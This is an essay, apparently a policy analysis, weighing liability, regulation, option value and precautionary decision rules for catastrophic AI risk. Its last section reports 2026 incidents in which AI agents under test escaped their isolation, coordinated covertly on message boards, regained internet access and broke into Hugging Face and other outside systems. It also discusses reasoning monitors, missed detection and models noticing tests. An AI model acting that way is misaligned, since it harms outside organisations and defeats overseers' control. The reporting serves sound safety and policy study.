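Sacks says that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI developers. Chisholm agrees and lists the laws that apply to AI today, including those on fraud, negligence, discrimination and price-fixing. He cites a Canadian airline whose chatbot invented a refund policy. A tribunal rejected the airline's claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own words and made the airline pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

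The economist Steven Shavell explained when this approach is enough in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). Liability and regulation both try to make a company take the precautions that are worth their cost. Liability does this by making the company expect to pay for harm, and regulation by telling the company what to do. Shavell identified four conditions that determine which works better. The table applies them to the refund and to a hypothetical model that helps someone start a pandemic.

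| Condition | Liability works better if | The invented refund | The pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company knows more than a regulator about the risk and how to reduce it. | Liability. The airline knows its own chatbot and refund policy. | Mixed. The developer knows the model, but governments know more about biological weapons. |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm it might do. | Liability. The sum is trivial for an airline. | Regulation. The damage could far exceed what the developer is worth. |
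| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can tell who harmed them and prove it in court. | Liability. The passenger has a record of the chat. | Regulation. Investigators may never trace the outbreak to a model. |
| Administrative cost | Hearing a few cases costs less than supervising everyone. | Liability. Regulators could not check every company's chatbot. | Mixed. Only a handful of developers need supervision. |

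Shavell thought that liability is usually better on grounds of knowledge and administrative cost, while regulation is better where those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it or may escape suit. The case for deregulation relies heavily on knowledge. Chisholm praises thousands of judges who learn from real disputes, and Wildavsky would have agreed. But a company's better knowledge makes the public safer only if the company has a reason to act on it, which depends on whether it expects to pay for the harm it causes.

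Suppose a company worth $100 billion wants to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage.

Expected harm: 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

Expected payment: at most 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

The company cannot pay more than it is worth, so it bears at most 1 per cent of the expected harm, even if every victim sues and every court rules correctly. If the release would earn it $5 billion, it gains by going ahead, although the expected harm is $100 billion. A safety measure that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the company only $500 million in expected payments, so a company that considers only profit will not buy it.

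A company's managers may well consider other things, such as their own lives, but liability does not give them that motive. A larger company has more to lose, and one worth $3 trillion would bear up to 30 per cent of the expected harm. Liability therefore works worst for small companies, which AI laws tend to exempt. It would not work for companies of any size in the case of extinction, because there would be no court and no one to sue.

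Shavell thought that society usually needs both regulation and liability, rather than regulation alone. In his view, regulation sets a minimum, and liability gives companies a reason to do more when they know of a danger that the rules missed. For that reason, he also thought that obeying the rules should not automatically protect a company from a lawsuit. Amodei's combination of regulation and liability is similar.

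### Punitive damages for near misses

In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes changing liability law to address disasters too large for a company to pay for. He would make developers strictly liable for harms from dangerous AI systems, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts would also award punitive damages in near misses, where an AI did limited harm but could easily have done far more. These damages would make the company pay for the risk of a catastrophe beforehand, since the catastrophe itself could leave the company without money or the public without working courts.

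Suppose the company's model also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a near miss with $100 million of damage, and that the near miss and the catastrophe never both happen. The company has only $100 billion, so after a $10 trillion catastrophe, $9.9 trillion would go unpaid. At a probability of 1 per cent, that is $99 billion of expected harm for which the company would never pay. The court could collect this amount only after a near miss, which has a 10 per cent chance, so it would have to award $990 billion, far more than the company has. The next table compares this with a smaller catastrophe and leaves out the $100 million, which hardly affects the result.

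| | $10 trillion catastrophe | $1 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected payment under ordinary liability | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Punitive damages needed after a near miss | $990 billion | $90 billion |
| Expected payment with punitive damages | $11 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of expected harm the company bears | 11 per cent | 100 per cent |

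Weil's fix fully solves the problem for the smaller catastrophe. It helps a good deal with the larger one, but the company still bears only about a ninth of that risk. The fix works best where near misses are much more common than catastrophes, and it achieves nothing if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself.

American law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and $90 billion is 900 times the $100 million of damage. In 2007 it said that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people who are not part of the case, let alone for harm that did not happen. A court would also need to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, which Castro says has no empirical basis, so someone who rejects regulation because the danger is speculative cannot easily accept Weil's version of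 liability.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. This would increase the money available for compensation, and insurers would have reason to inspect models and charge careless developers more. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest natural disaster the industry has faced, cost insurers roughly $100 billion in today's prices. American nuclear plants already have a compulsory insurance scheme, which pools about $16 billion for an accident, but they also need licences. Compulsory insurance would itself be a private form of approval before release, because a developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it.

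### Europe's liability rules

Constantin presents Europe as having chosen what Sacks recommends. In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for AI, and from 9 December 2026 the European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product. The maker of defective software must then pay for death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, even if it was not careless. Victims still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but courts can order companies to hand over evidence and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

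This makes it harder for companies to escape suit, one of Shavell's conditions. It does not address their ability to pay, since making a company liable for more does not give it more money. The rules also keep a defence for dangers that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes it. A developer could use that defence against a claim for the kind of unforeseen harm that critics of precaution say regulators will miss.

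The EU uses both regulation and liability. Its AI Act, which applies alongside the liability rules, requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. OpenAI informed the European regulators after the July incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

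## When critics of precaution accept it: catastrophic and irreversible harm

Sunstein objected to strict precaution because its supporters looked at only some of the risks, but he still thought governments should treat some harms differently from others. In "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006), he proposed replacing strict precaution with two narrower principles, using climate change as his main example. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, a government that does not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, it should take special care to guard against worst cases.

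Sunstein argues that strict precaution forbids every choice. This argument does not defeat the two principles for catastrophic and irreversible harm, because they treat safety like insurance. A government can refuse a precaution that is too expensive for the protection it provides.

### Paying to keep a choice open

The idea of the option comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed the decision whether to develop a piece of wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A government can dam a valley next year instead of this year, but it cannot restore the valley afterwards. If it may later learn more about what the valley is worth, it has an extra reason to wait, even if it doesn't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict such development to some extent. The French economist Claude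 Henry published a similar result the same year.

Option value, in this sense, is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. The OECD uses the more exact term "quasi-option value" and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. The government can allow it now, or spend 5 on a delay that shows whether it is safe and then allow it only if it is.

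Release now: (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = −10

Wait and learn: (0.9 × 100) − 5 = 85

The table adds two other choices, and a milder case in which the loss is only 500.

| Choice | Value if the possible loss is 1,000 | Value if the possible loss is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −10 | 40 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 85 | 85 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | −15 | 35 |

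In the milder case, the technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because releasing it now is worth 40, but waiting is worth 45 more. So a critic who shows that an activity's expected benefits exceed its expected harms has not shown that it should go ahead today.

This argument for delay applies only if people would learn something by waiting. If they would not, the government still should not release the technology when the possible loss is 1,000, but only because releasing it is a bad bet, and it will be just as bad in ten years. Anyone who argues for a pause in AI development on grounds of option value therefore has to say what people would learn during it.

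Delay can be worthwhile even if it provides only partial information about safety. Suppose it allows time for a test that catches half of all unsafe technologies and never labels a safe one unsafe. Waiting is then worth 35 when the possible loss is 1,000. The test would still be worth its cost of 5 if it caught only a sixth of unsafe technologies.

Irreversibility matters just as much. If people could withdraw an unsafe technology after losing only 20, releasing it now would be worth 88, slightly more than waiting. This supports Wildavsky's case for trial and error, as long as errors stay small and correctable. His other point, that people learn about danger mostly by using things, is harder to include in the calculation. If people can learn about a technology only by releasing it, waiting produces no information. The usual solution is a trial small enough that its failure would be tolerable.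 Developers can test an AI model before they release it, so a delay between training and release can produce information, whereas a ban on training would also prevent some of the tests.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value is distinct from the value of the information itself, although one sets a bound on the other. In the milder case, waiting is worth 85 if people use what they learn and 35 if they don't, so the option is worth 50. But the government gains only 45 compared with releasing the technology at once, because waiting costs 5. The difference is small here, but it would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on a long delay.

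Irreversibility can also count against regulation. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, because some equipment cannot be converted to another use, and gives investment in fishing fleets as an example. If a government orders power companies to replace their plants and the danger turns out to be small, the money cannot be recovered, so the government has a reason to wait before it regulates. Option value therefore favours whichever course is easier to reverse, and a temporary restriction is usually easier to reverse than either a permanent ban or the release of something nobody can recall.

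### Special care against worst cases

Sunstein gave three reasons for his catastrophic-harm principle. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a huge loss. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing 300 million people amounts to 3,000 expected deaths, but many people would treat the chance as zero. Second, politicians put off precautions when the burden falls on voters now and the benefits come only in the distant future. Third, regulators sometimes cannot assign a probability to a catastrophe.

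A good cost-benefit analysis would already include the first two reasons. Knightian uncertainty is more difficult. Under it, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could give a number for the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on that number.

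Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that there is uncertainty to which no probabilities can be assigned, because people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that the choices of his two Labradors also imply probabilities, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He doubts that anyone has a good basis for saying whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

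Complete uncertainty is rare, though. Regulators can often estimate a range of costs and benefits, and that is sometimes enough to make a decision. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs are $500 million and whose benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake wherever in that range the benefits fall. This method fails when the range of costs overlaps the range of benefits, as it does for a technology that might bring enormous wealth or kill everyone.

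#### Maximin and Rawls's three conditions

When the probabilities are unknown, the obvious cautious rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defended a version of the precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, most people would choose B, which is the maximin choice. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million, some might prefer A.

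Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue that a fair society would give special protection to its worst-off members. Rawls thought the rule was plausible when three conditions held together, but not for every choice. Gardiner argued that the three conditions together justify precaution. He added that the threat must be realistic, so that an invented disaster could not trigger the rule. The table gives his reasons for applying the conditions to climate change and the case for applying them to AI.

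| Rawls's condition | Climate change, according to Gardiner | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People have no reliable probabilities. | Met. The climate system is too complex to predict the size and timing of the costs. | Largely met. Experts disagree widely, and there is no record of similar events. |
| People care little for what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees. | Met. Cutting emissions is expensive but manageable. | Not met if the precaution means giving up advanced AI. |
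| The other options have outcomes that people can hardly accept. | Met. The costs may be catastrophic. | Met, if extinction or permanent loss of control is a realistic possibility. |

Sunstein disputes the second condition even for climate change, because nations that followed maximin would pay far more for energy, and poverty would rise. He thinks the condition fails for AI too, since removing its worst cases would also remove "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. People should avoid a catastrophe when they can do so by giving up very little, but he thinks real disputes are rarely that easy.

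Whether people "care little" for the gains depends on the precaution as well as on the technology. A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up nearly all the gains, so it fails Rawls's condition, as would any other measure that ruled out extinction. Protecting a model against theft would give up hardly any of the gains, but Gardiner's argument does not support this protection either. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, and extinction would still be possible with better protection against theft, so making it less likely does not count in the measure's favor. The same is true of other precautions that give up little.

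To justify a precaution with only minor drawbacks, people must at least judge that it makes disaster less likely. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak offers a rule that allows such a justification. She distinguishes avoiding unknown probabilities from avoiding risk, which means paying more attention to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are precise. She thinks risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution, and that it can let people give worst cases extra weight without ignoring everything else.

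The first technology in the earlier example, which brings 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not, shows how much difference this could make. Expected value favours releasing it if the chance of disaster is below about 9.1 per cent. A rule that gives bad outcomes more weight might start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement on it, multiplied by the square of that improvement's probability. Under this rule, the technology would be released only if the chance of disaster were below about 4.7 per cent. Maximin would forbid release however small the chance. The square is only one possible weighting and would need a defence, but under a rule of this kind, unlike maximin, a safety measure that halves the risk can count in favour of release.

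Mariam Thalos, another philosopher, doubts that one rule could be enough. In *There is no core to precaution*, she answers Gardiner with a set of precautionary practices from navigation, which she thinks match people's intuitions better than his principle. She denies that anyone can rank these practices from weak to strong. A ship's crew might keep a lookout, slow down in fog and stay well away from rocks, and no single formula produces all three. AI developers similarly combine tests, security and limits on use, and demanding that one decision rule justify them all would be odd.

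#### How far Sunstein goes

Sunstein does not rule out maximin. Economists have often objected that only people with an infinite dislike of risk should follow it, but he thinks this objection assumes that people know the probabilities. He would ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Maximin would require banning a new technology that could either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Sunstein thinks such a ban is hard to justify if $10 million is not a large sum for the country. Maximin looks much better when lives are at stake and the potential benefits are modest.

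He also warns against spending everything on catastrophes. A society might face 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and another 1,000 that are merely very bad, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it could use up its resources on the first few potential catastrophes and have nothing left for the harms it should expect. Wildavsky and Weiner had made nearly the same complaint in 1978.

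The best case matters too, because eliminating a risk may also eliminate what Sunstein calls a possible "miracle". A society that gave up AI to avoid extinction might also give up cures for most diseases. Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable where the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and "wait and learn" would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

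That is a large concession, but he does not say how strong the measures should be or how to tell when waiting is imprudent. He admits that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases. Opponents of AI safety laws can fairly cite him for the rule that governments must count the risks on both sides, but not for the view that a danger without a known probability is too speculative to act on.

### Risking ruin again and again

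Another argument concerns small risks that people take many times. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a principle as strict as any that Sunstein attacked. It forbids an action unless the action's proponents show that scientists are nearly certain it is safe. But the principle applies only where the possible harm would be irreversible and spread through the whole system, as in human extinction. For local harms, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and they agree with critics that using precaution everywhere would stop people taking necessary risks.

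They compare extinction to the ruin of a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the table. In mathematics this is an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. If each trial carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 trials is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

Taleb and his co-authors use one in 10,000 as their example of a risk that seems small. Taking that risk 10,000 times leaves about a 37 per cent chance of survival.

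A high average return does not protect a gambler from ruin. If many gamblers each have a 99 per cent chance of increasing their fortune by 10 per cent in every round, and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all, the average return is almost 9 per cent a round. After 100 rounds their average fortune would be about 5,000 times what they started with, but 63 per cent of them would have nothing. The average is high only because the survivors are extremely rich, and humanity has only one history, so it can't share in the gains of luckier civilisations.

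The argument is a good reason not to judge each trial separately. A 1 per cent risk may look acceptable for one very useful AI model, but if developers accept the same risk for every new generation, the total risk soon grows to a level few people would accept. A regulator that considers only the current model will underestimate the danger of its policy.

However, ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the risk does not fall fast enough. If the first trial carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin and people learn enough to halve the risk each time, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent, even if the trials never end. Wildavsky could say that this is how trial and error is supposed to work. He would have to show that the risk is falling, which people could know only by finding and correcting failures short of ruin. If AI becomes more powerful faster than it becomes safer, the risk of each trial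 will rise instead.

Taleb and colleagues' second argument is weaker. They measure harm by both its severity and its duration, so harm that lasts for ever is infinite, and any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But a benefit that lasted for ever would be infinite by the same measure, and they simply assume that all gains are finite. The argument also cannot guide a choice in which every option carries some chance of ruin. If a new vaccine and an uncontrolled pandemic could both end civilisation, both have infinite expected harm, and the calculation cannot rank them. The sensible choice is the option with the lower chance of ruin, and finding it requires some estimate of the probabilities but no infinities.

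The paper's two final examples also show how much its argument depends on deciding which harms could spread everywhere. The paper puts genetically modified crops in the ruin category and calls for severe limits on them, but it treats harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood. Ten years later, Sunstein thought genetically modified crops already looked badly dated as an example of when to use maximin. Farmers have grown them commercially for about thirty years without any sign of global disaster.

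A long record without ruin can refute the claim that an established technology carries a high yearly risk, but not the claim that repeated small risks will eventually add up. If a technology had a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin each year, people would have about a 4 per cent chance of surviving thirty years of it, so thirty safe years are good evidence that the risk is lower. With a yearly risk of one in 10,000, they would have a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving thirty years, so the same record is almost no evidence against a risk that small. The likely reply, that a record without ruin proves nothing because evidence of ruin comes too late by definition, is therefore only partly true. For a new kind of AI, there is hardly any record at all.

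### Is stopping irreversible too?

Critics can also use all these arguments against precaution. If a delay causes deaths, they are irreversible. If a hostile government builds advanced AI first, it may gain power that nobody can take back. And if AI would have prevented some other disaster, stopping it could lead to ruin. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that the argument from catastrophic harm is theoretically sound but doubt that it has obvious implications for AI. They are not convinced that the risks are "more infinite" than the benefits, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

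This reply establishes that both sides involve irreversible harm, but not that the two sides are equal. Suppose a treatment would save a million lives a year, and regulators delay it for two years. Up to two million people who could have been saved die, and their deaths are irreversible, but later patients still benefit from the treatment. A permanent ban would deny it to those patients too. A disaster that kills everyone would leave no treatment, no patients and nobody who could reconsider the decision.

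Delaying a benefit is therefore a smaller loss than never getting it, though the loss may still be terrible. Some economists have tried to calculate how much a delay is worth, which depends on how long it lasts and how much it lowers the risk.

Delays don't always stay temporary, though. Nuclear construction in the United States almost stopped without any formal ban. Winter and Bullock warn that governments find it difficult and expensive to change course once they have committed to a way of regulating. A fixed end date reduces this danger if lawmakers don't renew the pause out of habit. Supporters of a pause have to defend the delay they are likely to get, which may be longer than the one they ask for.

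The argument about rivals has a similar weakness. Winter and Bullock say that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue AI research if liberal democracies restricted it. If a rival would cause the same catastrophe a year later, stopping at home only delays it by a year, but the delay is useful if people spend it improving safeguards that the rival would also adopt. A rival's progress may also depend on stolen models and published research, which a government at home can influence. The case for stopping is weakest where the rival is close behind, does not care about safety and can progress without those models and research.

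The symmetry reply is most serious when it concerns other catastrophes that AI might prevent, because it then compares extinction with extinction. Suppose that war, disease and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and that advanced AI would halve this. Delaying AI by ten years would then add about half a percentage point to the chance of extinction from these dangers. The delay would still make extinction less likely overall if it reduced the risk from AI itself from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, but more likely if it reduced that risk only to 4.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example shows that someone who uses the argument needs to estimate how much danger AI would remove and how soon, rather than only point out that it might prevent a pandemic.

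Winter and Bullock rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually brought net benefits in the long term. The economist John Maynard Keynes criticised this kind of reasoning in 1937. He wrote that people cope with an unknown future partly by assuming that the present is a better guide to it than past experience justifies. Sunstein applies this criticism to the belief that AI will not cause horrific harm because earlier inventions did not. The historical record is a reasonable starting point for most inventions, but it is weakest for a technology that might differ from earlier ones in its potential for catastrophic harm.

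### "Radical optionality"

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, try to avoid choosing between speed and safety. They want governments to hold off on heavy rules for now while building up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Their strategy takes the idea of option value, used earlier to justify preserving a valley, and applies it to a government's ability to act.

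They assume that AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it to some degree because it will have military uses, and that governments cannot wait until such AI exists to build the capacity for oversight, because building it takes years.

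#### The argument from nuclear weapons

Winter and Bullock agree with critics of precaution about nuclear power, writing that overregulation of reactors has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But nobody concludes from this that governments should let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If advanced AI matters as much in war as nuclear fission did, leaving it unregulated will be as hard to defend as allowing those sales. They argue that support for permissionless innovation in AI usually depends on an unstated assumption that AI will not become that powerful.

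This argument is a good reply to anyone who opposes all regulation on principle, but it is less effective against Thierer, who already accepts restrictions on uranium and bazookas. The comparison is also limited because ordinary people lose nothing when they cannot buy a nuclear bomb, whereas a model that could help design a weapon might also write software and diagnose illness, so an equally strict rule for AI would sacrifice much more. The argument does establish that a good record for hands-off policy on ordinary products is weak evidence that it would work for a technology with the military importance of the bomb.

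Winter and Bullock don't conclude that governments should write strict rules now. They think detailed rules on nuclear weapons would have been foolish before anyone was developing the weapons. They also cite the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a home-taping law that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

#### What governments would do now

Winter and Bullock recommend measures that they think would hardly slow innovation:

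- Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information, such as test results, to a government office. Outside auditors would check it later.
- The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their company had broken no law.
- Governments would pay for better testing of models, hire more experts and help companies protect their models from theft.
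- Agencies would be able to update definitions quickly, and some rules would take effect only if a specified event occurred.
- Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

They estimate that one reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The usual objection that safety laws crush startups is weak against such a rule. They argue for flexible definitions by citing the $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

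The strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They would fund a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of helping, because so much depends on how AI turns out. The reasoning resembles Sunstein's point about the expected value of catastrophes. They do not apply it to rules that would slow AI down, because slower AI might itself make catastrophe more likely. This position is consistent, but it makes the whole strategy depend on their judgment that lost innovation is the only serious drawback. Money and skilled staff are also limited, and a government could use them against other dangers.

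Critics on the other side worry that a government with more capacity to regulate will regulate too much. Winter and Bullock take this seriously and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They worry more about emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies, so they do not recommend a large expansion of such powers.

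#### Options that expire

An option helps a government only if the government can use it in time. Winter and Bullock make part of this point when they warn that if governments start preparing only once the dangers are obvious, the best moment for proportionate action will probably have passed. But even a prepared government has to notice the danger, agree that it is real and have the legal power to stop it, all before the harm becomes irreversible. Whether AI will give enough warning is a separate question.

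For the technology with a possible loss of 1,000, waiting was worth 85 because the government learned the truth and could then block an unsafe release. If the government learns the truth but cannot block anything, the company releases the technology regardless, and waiting is worth −15, the same as if the government had learned nothing. If the government can stop an unsafe release one time in four, waiting is worth 10.

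Reports, tests and expert staff help a government learn the truth, but most do not give it the power to stop a release. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, and they use this to argue against overriding state laws too early. That low output is also a problem for their own plan, which would often require Congress to act quickly once the danger was clear. Of their proposals, rules that take effect when a specified event occurs come closest to solving this, because legislators can agree on them in advance. For example, a law could say that if a model passes a certain test of its ability to help make biological weapons, its developer may not release it until an agency has approved the safeguards.

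Amodei's proposed power to block dangerous models would serve the same purpose. It would burden developers little until a government used it, but it is a much stronger measure than a reporting requirement, and a government could abuse it. A government that declines the power for fear of abuse may have excellent information about a coming disaster but no way to prevent it.

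## Whether society can learn from AI failures in time

In an online discussion, Adam Thierer recommended Wildavsky's books to Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress. Thierer quoted Wildavsky's warning about trial without error and said his next book would extend Wildavsky's framework to AI. Crawford largely agreed, but replied that nobody can learn or recover from an existential mistake, and that the worse a risk is, the more people need to analyse and plan beforehand.

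Crawford is right that society cannot learn from extinction, but few AI failures will be that bad, and society cannot learn from even a minor failure if nobody notices it. Wildavsky's case for learning safety by trial and error works only when society can survive an error, notice it, trace its cause and correct it before the next trial. AI has met some of these conditions much better than others.

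### Survivable harms

AI has already done damage, most of it limited. The best-documented failure of 2026 came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data and gained wide access to Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's own customers lost nothing.

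The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates such incidents at Level 2 on a warning scale of 0 to 4. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

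This record is weak evidence about more capable systems, just as the fact that a bridge has held light lorries is weak evidence that it will hold heavier ones. OpenAI did not stop the agents until after they had broken into Hugging Face. The damage stayed small because the agents were only looking for answers to their test and were bad at hiding their tracks. OpenAI had not built either limit as a safeguard, so neither offers much reassurance about a model with a broader goal or more skill.

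The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more hopeful. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they defend a "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour will become obvious while AI is still far from being able to do serious harm. The incidents of 2026 fit this hypothesis well, but every case will fit it until the first one that comes without warning. The skills that would let a model do serious harm might also help it avoid detection.

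Others disagree about how close the July attack came to something worse. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) quote Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the attack. She felt it was more than halfway to an AI takeover and was not sure people would get such a clear warning again before it was too late. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) objects to a podcaster's description of the agents as a series of secret civilisations. He cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thought the attack showed mainly that companies must test and isolate their models much better. Cotra's estimate is a personal judgment, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, but it is compatible with Seth's point.

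### How the attacks of summer 2026 came to light

OpenAI took more than two months to understand what its agents were doing. The dates in the table come from its own account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on an improvised message board. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who later handle the July outage do not know how significant this is. |
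| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and security staff begin repairs. |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service. Agents have already regained internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials online and break into its systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack. |
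| 21 July | OpenAI announces that it was involved. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It says that the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The failure was therefore detectable with the right monitoring, which is somewhat reassuring.

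Other organisations had similar failures. Simonnet, in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, counts four organisations whose agents got out of tests and into other people's systems. In two cases, the testers had left the agents connected to the internet. Meta learned of its incident from a testing partner. Anthropic found its own only when it reviewed old tests.

AI failures can be too rare for spot checks to find reliably. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the working systems of outside organisations. In one, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real computers before automated scanners caught it. An auditor who checked 1,000 of the runs at random would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the three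 incidents.

Incidents also happen in tests run by experts, so careless companies are only part of the explanation. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done potentially harmful things to real people and organisations during its tests. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* says that the models tried, among other things, to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. Martin, in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, stresses that the institute ran the tests itself and deserves its reputation as the leading independent tester. If the institute can lose control of a test, other testers can too. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are now investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments went wrong.

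Many failures in ordinary use are also hard to see. In *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations between people and chatbots. In 79 per cent of the AI's failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some users may have noticed and said nothing, but a developer who relies on complaints would still miss most of these failures. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

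In response to the attacks, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning in all training and tests that let its more capable models use tools. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These are good measures, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI can drop them. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs American policy work at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in August that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. He wanted mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate serious cases and more information about how companies use their models internally.

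### Tracing the cause

Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who or what had attacked it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). OpenAI could identify its own agents as the attackers four days after Hugging Face's announcement because it had records of their actions and written reasoning. If a criminal had run a published model on rented computers, there might have been no such records, and the attacker might still be unknown.

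OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, learned in a total of six days at the company. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, rather than the one or two that had first seemed responsible, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

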